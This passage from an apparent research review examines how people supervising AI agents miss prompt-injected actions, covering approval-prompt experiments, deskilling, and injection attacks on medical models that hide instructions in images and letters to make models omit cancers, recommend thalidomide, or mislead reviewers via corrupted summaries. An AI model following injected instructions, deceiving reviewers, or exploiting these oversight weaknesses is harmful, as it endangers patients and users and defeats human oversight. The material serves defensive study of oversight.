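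People who review agent actions lack feedback that might correct their mistakes, because an injected action they approved looks like a completed task. Baggage screeners could at least in principle learn of a knife they missed. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets later became rare. This suggests mixing planted test cases into the actions people review and telling them promptly when they miss one.

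### Loss of skill among supervisors

The four mechanisms affect whether a reviewer who could recognise a harmful action does so. Prolonged supervision may also make people less able to recognise one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate as much of a job as they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator's skills gradually fade without practice, and a more reliable machine gives the operator less practice. Yet taking over when something has gone wrong tends to need more skill than normal operation does.

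*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task do less of the searching, doubting and comparing that would teach them to judge it. They also lose track of what the agent has done and fall back on shortcuts when it asks for approval. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, because tired people accept those. This would make later reviews even harder.

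This position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence it cites is uneven. In research it describes, experienced developers supervising coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that skilled people take shortcuts, but not that supervising agents had made them worse reviewers. A study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model is even less direct evidence, since those people weren't supervising anything. The feedback loop through training is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

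Stronger evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same months, such as the mix of patients.

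Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they must keep in mind. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt, and neither side has data from years of agent use. They also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can make them more trusting.

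A reviewer can sometimes spot an injected action with quite ordinary knowledge. For example, a secretary who writes to local practices every day would probably notice an unfamiliar address. If an agent handles that correspondence for a year, there may be nobody left in the office who knows the addresses well enough to notice.

### How much of this evidence comes from agents

Little of the evidence for the four mechanisms comes directly from people supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve, and developers' accounts of tedious, repetitive reviewing. These reports and accounts suggest that people do stop checking, but they aren't enough to distinguish habituation, complacency and automation bias from one another.

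The analogy is closest for habituation, because approving a phone's permission request is nearly the same decision as approving an agent's action. But a third of the requests in the experiment with students were forbidden, and a far smaller share of an agent's requests would be harmful. The students also had a short list of forbidden permissions to look for, while reviewers of agents seldom have such definite criteria.

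The evidence on complacency comes mainly from simulated control tasks in which faults appear on a gauge, whereas an injected action may show no visible fault. In the mammography study, experts judged a single image, and the wrong suggestions were neither persuasive nor adapted to the reader, whereas an attacker's text could be both. For rare targets, the email experiment is a better guide than the baggage images because its volunteers handled messages, but they worked without an agent. These differences mostly suggest that reviewing an agent's actions is harder than the experimental tasks. However, many reviewers know the task and the people involved much better than a laboratory volunteer could.

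### Whether it helps to tell people to be careful

Reminding staff to be more careful, as managers often do after a mistake, may not keep them checking. The students in the permission experiment had received clear instructions, a quiz and a warning about their course credit, but their refusals still fell by 23 percentage points in three weeks. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. The physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

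Experience has helped in some studies, but only partly. The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to choose the right category despite a wrong suggestion, but they still chose the wrong one more than half the time. Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed about 30% of cancers in test cases slipped into their normal work, where cancer is rare, but 12% when half the cases they saw were cancers.

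Technical knowledge may even make some people more willing to ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, were more likely than others to click through several kinds of warning about malicious or fraudulent websites. But this wasn't true of every kind of warning, and using Linux is only a rough sign of skill. Linux users may also have had good reason to think a given threat couldn't harm them.

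Accountability has a better record than general reminders. In one experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey review, people made fewer errors with an automated aid when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. According to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, Dratsch also recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions, showing them how probable each of the AI's outputs is, and teaching them how the system reasons. The mammography study tested none of these measures.

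Training works better when people see the system fail. In another experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, some trainees were only told that an automated aid could make mistakes, while others saw it make them during training. The second group checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Reviewers of an agent that seldom goes wrong see few mistakes, so their employer would have to stage some.

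## How often do people catch a harmful action in an approval prompt?

Estimates range from about one in seven to two in three. The lowest estimate comes from the conditions closest to everyday work, where harmful actions were rare and nobody had warned the reviewers to expect one.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked the user before each of these actions. In August 2026 the company began replacing most of those prompts with auto mode, an AI classifier that blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment the company used to justify the change.

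A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, which gives the full breakdown:

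| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little protection on top of auto mode. They blocked only 5% of the harmful commands it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all harmful commands.

The human catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The decline is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve prompts from the start.

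The published results also don't include how often the testers refused safe commands. Someone who refuses a few prompts at random will stop some dangerous commands by chance. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, the 5% of dangerous commands they caught late in a session was little better than chance.

### Approvals in everyday use

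Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). As with clinicians' override rates, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The rate may have risen because people are paying less attention, because the agent is proposing fewer bad actions, or because different people are now seeing the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

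Many users turn off at least some of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the remaining sessions, they would catch about 10% across all sessions.

Standing permissions reduce the number of prompts further, and an injected action covered by one never reaches a reviewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic puts the share allowing any shell command at 5%, and another 43% allow general-purpose tools such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can.

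Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary use, since the comparison included only flagged sessions.

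### How far to trust the 13.6% figure

The testers were not working on their own code, which probably lowered their catch rate. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted the project, and they may have assumed that the test environment was disposable. They also knew less than a project's usual developer about which commands were normal. Their expertise is uncertain, because they are "professional testers" in the article but "paid developers" in a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Some professional testers might not recognise a dangerous shell command.

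Other features of the experiment probably raised the catch rate. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Every session also contained a dangerous command, whereas a developer might work for months without seeing one.

The planted command didn't come from a live injection, so no attacker had tried to disguise it as part of the task. That should have made it easier to catch than a real injected action. The testers did lack other clues that a real attack might leave, such as a strange change in the agent's plan, because only the prompt's text changed. But the command was clearly dangerous, which is a strong clue in itself, so the experiment probably overestimates how often people would catch a well-disguised injection.

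The 89% figure for auto mode needs similar caution, because nobody had designed these commands to get past it. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the independent security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) has since reported getting past it with injected instructions.

Finally, Anthropic was promoting the product that removes the prompts, so it had a reason to prefer a large gap between people and software. It could have influenced the gap by choosing the commands, the instructions and which results to publish. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they suited the classifier. Even so, a vendor recorded the decisions, the testers didn't know what was being measured, and a split of 800 to 6 is too large to result from modest choices of this kind. Willison accepts that constant approval requests lead to unsafe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation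 of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people catch few dangerous actions when they approve a long series of prompts on work that isn't theirs. It is weaker evidence about the clinician in the referral case, who might see five requests a day about patients she knows. She could well catch more than 13.6% of obviously dangerous requests, but less than that of requests that look like ordinary referrals.

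### Why players of a browser game did better

Players caught about two-thirds of threats in a public browser game that asked them to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Players worked against a clock and lost points for approving threats or blocking safe commands.

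They missed 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, and 35% of the commands that reached beyond the task, such as one that reads stored passwords. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous, so the gap between the two groups may be even wider for commands of similar difficulty.

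Differences in how common harmful actions were could explain much of this gap. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, whereas each tester in the experiment saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of safe ones. In the earlier model of a reviewer who gives each action a suspicion score, legitimate actions averaged 0 and harmful ones 2. If that reviewer sets the threshold that minimises mistakes, they catch 75% of harmful actions when 34% of all actions are harmful, but only 17% when 2% are. These rates are close to those in the game and the experiment, but the model doesn't show that prevalence caused the gap, only that it could have.

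Forewarning would have a similar effect. The game's players knew from the start that some commands were threats and that their task was to find them. The testers weren't warned, and every prompt before the dangerous one was presumably routine. Since prevalence and forewarning both differed between the two groups, the results can't show how much each contributed. To separate them, researchers would have to show people the same commands at several levels of prevalence, with and without a warning.

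Players may also have been unusually interested in security, because the game attracted attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. That interest would have raised their catch rate, while the time limit would have lowered it.

Some players caught threats by blocking almost everything. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. Another group, 7% of players, approved every command.

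The most commonly missed threat looked like an ordinary instruction to run a script called "analyze" that was already in the project. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script also sent data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved the instruction. The game had three threats of this kind, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to leak data or run hostile code. An attacker who can alter a file the agent will later run could therefore get a harmful action approved under a familiar name.

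Players also missed more threats towards the end of a run. Wauters notes that fatigue might explain this, but so might players rushing as time ran out.

A more controlled study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found a catch rate close to the game's, at a similar prevalence. Participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions (39%) went beyond what the user asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of these and 5.9% of the actions the task required. In the suspicion-score model, those rates correspond to a difference of about 1.8 between the average scores of the two kinds of action, close to the 2 assumed above.

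Some approvals were probably not mistakes, since people might welcome a little extra help. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action raises the catch rate to 68%. Yan didn't warn participants about an attack, but first asked them which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take, which may have made them more alert. The study had no attacker and no real money at stake, so it measures how people judge an overeager agent rather than a deceived one.

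### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

None of these studies included outside material designed to mislead both the agent and the person. The nearest evidence concerns dark patterns, which are interface designs, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data, that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Like an injection, a dark pattern comes from an outsider who wants the agent to act against its user's interests, but it works through the page's design rather than planted instructions.

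Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave 22 people 16 tasks on mock shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one dark pattern. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the other eight. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The researchers didn't tell participants the study was about dark patterns.

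Compared with people working alone, people overseeing the agent avoided ten of the dark patterns more often and two less often. The other four caught nobody in either condition. Five patterns gave overseers the most trouble:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful options selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
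| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In an earlier phase of the study, Operator did the same tasks without a supervisor. It asked the user for confirmation on these five and avoided the other eleven dark patterns by itself, so some of the apparent benefit of human oversight probably came from the agent's own good choices. Supervisors were least reliable on the tasks where Operator would normally have left the decision to them, although they still did better on four of the five than people working alone. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one person's decision could change a percentage by about nine points.

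Oversight often helped because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a trick without recognising it. This habit helps against clumsy attacks, but they would have no reason to stop an injected action that fits the task.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. When asked about dark patterns after each task, participants said they had noticed none 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and ignored the alternatives. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the page and realised they might be too small. The display made this worse by putting the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and 13 said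 they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. An approval prompt that describes a single action would show the reviewer even less of the surrounding page.

### Evidence from developers at work

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an independent repeat of the experiment with 1,053 testers. Other recent research on developers also suggests that many approvals involve little checking, though it measures their habits rather than how often they catch harmful actions.

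Developers can become more likely to approve AI agents' code as they review more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

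These reviewers may have had good reason to become more lenient towards agents. The agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of this. Reviewing a code change is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt, so the effect may not be the same size for permission prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers may overstate how careful developers are, because people don't always notice when their attention has slipped.

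The developers' caution also doesn't match the threat very well. About three-quarters said they check more carefully when an agent tries to change or delete files or gain greater privileges, and 98.1% said they were more willing to grant read-only access. But to steal data, an attacker may only need the agent to read a file and then contact a website.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

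Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but it doesn't show that knowing about such problems makes people careless.

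The 65 survey respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. This gives little reason to assume that people take more care when the stakes are higher, although the sample was not representative and the survey relied on self-reports.

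## What happens when the reviewer relies on the agent's own account?

When a reviewer judges an action by the agent's summary, an attack that corrupted the action may also have corrupted the summary. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could read the command they were approving, but people who use agents for letters, records and messages often see only a summary of what the agent read, a recommendation, or a draft ready to sign.

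In the referral case, the approval prompt might ask the clinician to "send the records to the referring practice, as requested in the letter". The agent wrote that line after reading the letter, so the hidden text was in the model's input both when it proposed the action and when it explained it. Because the action and the explanation both depend on the letter, they could agree even if the letter were malicious, yet the clinician takes their agreement as confirmation.

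So a reviewer's catch rate depends partly on the agent. Suppose the clinician blocks 90% of injected actions when the agent's account contains some sign of them, and 10% when it contains none. In the public competition described earlier, about 24% of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 left no sign in the final answer, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, the clinician would block 71% of Claude's injected actions and 48% of Gemini's, even if she were equally attentive to both. The 90% and 10% are assumptions, but she would block a smaller share of Gemini's under any pair of rates where the first is higher than the second.

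False statements are easier to check than omissions. If the agent claims an address belongs to the referring practice, the clinician can look it up. But a summary that leaves out a tumour reads like the summary of a patient who doesn't have one, so she has no particular reason to open the original.

### People working with compromised agents

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice that an agent is misleading them. Its 303 participants, recruited online, each did three of nine everyday or professional tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. A tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the task, and nobody told them the study was about security. The attacks worked in 98.9% of trial runs with GPT-4o, the model behind the agents, so almost every participant faced a real deception.

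In the hiring task, hidden text in a CV exaggerated one candidate's qualifications. In the email task, a malicious message made the agent send personal information to the attacker and then delete the evidence. A travel agent added $10 to one company's fares so that a competitor looked cheaper. In the medical task, the agent wrote a report on a patient's depression questionnaire, and hidden text in the file made it give a dangerously high score even though the patient wasn't severely depressed.

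After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Those who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as perceiving the attack, and those who also correctly described how it worked counted as identifying it. Among participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% perceived the attack and 2.7% identified it.

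Neither figure measures how often reviewers caught an attack. The 2.7% is probably too low, because a reviewer can refuse a suspicious action without understanding the attack. But people who answered "unsure" may still have accepted the agent's work, and they may have been unsure about something unrelated to the attack. Perception was also self-reported. Because every task contained an attack, the study can't show how often people would suspect an honest agent.

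The 8.6% is probably also a share of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of participants. Elsewhere they count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The figures are consistent if those 85 people each noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

In the medical task, only 7.3% of participants noticed the attack, although anyone who added up the patient's answers could have found the wrong score. Participants rated this attack the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5. Li and colleagues conclude that people can know a task is risky and still not act more carefully. However, in their sample questionnaire, the rating question comes just after a description of the manipulation, so the rating doesn't show that participants recognised the danger while working. Only 24 participants worked in healthcare, so the result is weak evidence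 about clinicians.

### Expertise and habits of checking

Participants with advanced computing or coding skills noticed fewer attacks than the others. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of these experts noticed anything wrong, while 8.1% of other participants did. When the agent misjudged a job candidate's code, 9.1% of experts and 13.5% of others noticed. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focused on the quality of the agent's output and assumed it had reached that output honestly.

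That explanation is plausible, but the overall gap (6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer) is small enough to be due to chance. The difference by education is clearer. People with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. Neither result shows that medical expertise would be a disadvantage. In the mammography study described earlier, the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions, probably because they could judge the image for themselves.

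Li and colleagues used participants' comments to identify six patterns that led people to miss attacks. Many were so absorbed in finishing the task that they paid no attention to security (task-focused tunnelling). Some checked the agent's first few results and trusted the rest (partial verification), while others knew of a risk but accepted it because the agent was useful (utility override). Some saw security warnings as evidence of a well-made system (transparency preference), and some assumed that an agent that performed well must be safe (algorithmic adherence). Good experiences also made people less careful over time (vigilance degradation).

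Several of these patterns overlap with automation complacency and automation bias. Partial verification is particularly useful to an attacker, who can let the agent handle the first few items correctly and corrupt a later one. Li and colleagues also argue that the patterns reinforce one another until people stop using their own judgement. Their evidence for this sequence is comments from different people after a single session, so it doesn't show that anyone went through all of it.

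How careful people said they were was a poor guide to whether they would notice an attack. Participants who said they often double-checked AI output noticed 8.3% of attacks, and those who said they checked less often noticed 8.2%. Participants who said they had little trust in the agent during a task noticed 23.2%, compared with 7.0% for those who reported more trust. But they reported their trust after the task, so noticing something odd may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust helping them notice.

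### Warnings that raised trust

Li and colleagues gave each participant one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, an icon and short reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced suspicious output. The table shows the share of attacks that participants noticed with each warning.

| Warning | Computing experts | Other participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
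| Disclaimer at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 18.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts the task | 22.2% | 26.5% | 25.0% |

Only 24% of those shown the disclaimer remembered seeing it. More people remembered the interrupting alert, which also raised correct identification from 2.7% to 17.2%, but participants still missed three-quarters of the attacks. The comparison is less reliable because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes, one with about 100 people per warning and the other with 183 for the disclaimer and 60 for each of the others.

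The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. Perception rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, where participants could look at the format, and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, where they could follow a citation. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email, where checking took more effort. An alert can make people stop, but it doesn't give them an independent source to check the agent's account against.

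Participants who missed the attack despite the reminders and alerts often said they trusted AI systems more after the study, and some explained that the warnings had made them feel safe. People who take a warning as evidence that the software is protecting them may check even less next time. However, trust was self-reported, and the study didn't test whether participants became less careful in later tasks.

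More encouragingly, Li and colleagues found that over 90% of people who perceived an attack after seeing reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future. But this is a stated intention, from people who had just learned that the agents were compromised. The study's alerts would also be hard to match at work, where software must first recognise suspicious output and will sometimes raise false alarms.

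### Doctors checking drafts

Doctors have begun to review AI-written text in their ordinary work, including replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply. The researchers had included factual errors or harmful omissions in four of the drafts.

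The 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each of the four got past at least 13 doctors. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Since they missed the errors in about 67% of all the erroneous drafts, they must have edited at least a fifth of them and still left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would therefore count some drafts with missed errors as carefully reviewed.

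This was a small simulation with no real patients, and errors were far more common than injected text is likely to be, which should have made them easier to catch. Doctors may be more selective when a patient's health is at stake. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in trials in working clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. But a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real messages found that AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved, Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. Doctors under pressure to save time may therefore edit less.

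Human checking can work much better when the reviewer has another source of information. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who dictated a note, or took part in the conversation it records, remembers at least some of what was said, while someone who asks an agent to summarise an unread letter has no memory of its contents to check against. Even for clinical notes, *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, and clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

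*For the record* and the simulation with patient messages both concern ordinary software mistakes. An attacker, however, can choose an error that sounds medically reasonable and repeat it wherever the agent is likely to look. The clinician may then find the same error, such as a false allergy, in the summary, the draft reply and the agent's explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, confident text could strengthen automation bias, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

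### Prompt injection in medical models

In tests on medical tasks, injected instructions have made models miss cancers and recommend dangerous drugs. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy images and photographs of skin. In the attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put some of these instructions in the text of the request and others in the images, in tiny or low-contrast lettering that was hard for people to see.

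| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed many cancers even without an attack, so no hospital should have relied on them to read scans. The increase in missed cancers under attack still shows that an outsider who can alter an image may be able to control the report.

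Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In one of the 12 scenarios, the attack promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient with nausea. Some attacks supplied invented research summaries or treatment guidelines. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 conversations without an attack.

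Larger models also failed a follow-up test that used only the thalidomide scenario. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. In these experiments, though, the attack altered the user's message, as a malicious browser extension might. Models are supposed to follow their users, so this attack is harder to resist than an instruction in a referral letter.

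An attack's route can also affect how serious the errors are. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared instructions in the user's question with instructions in retrieved documents, such as a false update to a guideline, across 13 open-weight models. When the attack came through documents, a larger share of the harmful answers were moderately rather than severely dangerous. A doctor could find such errors harder to notice than a recommendation of thalidomide, although the benchmark didn't test this.

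None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which resist injection much better in the general tests described earlier. Recent medical research has continued to use older models. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) found that false text displayed throughout a surgical video cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and GPT-o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%. These results show that medical subject matter doesn't by itself make a model cautious, but we can't use them to estimate how often a current model would fail in a hospital.

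### Asking the model to check itself

A reviewer who doubts an agent's conclusion might ask for its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's intermediate steps stay accurate when an attack targets the conclusion. They told models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood in a video before deciding whether it showed bleeding. Without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro got every step right in clips that showed bleeding. When the video carried a false message that no bleeding had been detected, its accuracy on those steps fell to between 73% and 90%, and its final answer was right 77% of the time. GPT-o4-mini-high judged the flow correctly only 37% of the time. A surgeon reading the explanation could therefore find a false observation supporting the false conclusion.

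The test used only ten bleeding clips, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Asking models to reason in steps had mixed results. Under attack, Qwen 2.5-VL reached the right conclusion more often with step-by-step reasoning than without it (67% against 42%), but GPT-o4-mini-high reached it less often (37% against 50%).

Asking the model whether its advice is safe is no more dependable. In the conversations Lee and colleagues simulated, the patient asked about safety after receiving the unsafe recommendation. The three small models still gave the manipulated advice in their next answer in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. The question sometimes led a model to reconsider, but a reassuring reply was poor evidence that the drug was safe.

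A second copy of the model can make the same mistake as the first. Clusmann and colleagues had one copy check another's answer, search the image for malicious content, and either repeat the answer or write a better one. This did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Instructions to behave ethically did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. Current models might make better supervisors, but one that reads the same malicious image still has to resist the attack itself.

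### What doctors can see in a corrupted answer

*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing doctors and injected text together. The researchers hid instructions in hospital discharge letters and medical images, then asked Gemma 3, an open model, about the letters and images. One attack made the model leave out diagnoses. In one example, the unmanipulated answer named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated answer offered only general reassurance. Another attack made the model recommend nifedipine, a blood pressure drug.

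Two physicians read a sample of 234 answers without seeing the letters or images behind them. They flagged almost none of the answers from which the attack had removed diagnoses. They flagged far more of the drug recommendations based on manipulated images, an average of 87% or 74% depending on how the researchers had delivered the attack. Many of those recommendations cited an "institutional prescribing note", which was a clue to the manipulation. The answers with missing diagnoses contained no such clue, and the physicians had nothing else to compare them with.

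Hauke and colleagues also used software to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language, then had another AI model check the translation for signs of manipulation. In one version of the omission attack on letters, the checker caught 49 of 50 manipulated cases from the translations and wrongly flagged 1 of 50 clean ones. It caught only 2 of the 50 manipulated cases when given the answers alone.

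The method did poorly against the most covert drug attack. The model recommended nifedipine in all 50 letters, but the translated activity revealed the manipulation in only 7, and the answers revealed it in none. With another model, Llama 3.3, the checker did no better than chance against the same attack, flagging 12% of manipulated cases and 12% of clean ones. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which hospitals that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

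Other evidence suggests that people struggle to recognise tampering from medical text alone. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026), participants knew that someone might have used AI to alter some of the doctors' notes they read. They still missed 223 of 348 altered notes (64.1%), and more than half of the notes they flagged were genuine.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested whether two doctoral students in medicine could find the false texts among 200. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of false texts found with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.49 out of 1 when 20 texts were false and 0.09 when two were. Part of that drop would occur even if the students stayed equally attentive, because false texts were rarer. A reader who always found half of the false texts and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones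 would drop from about 0.51 to 0.16. Whatever the cause, most of the flagged texts that a clinic's staff investigated would be genuine.

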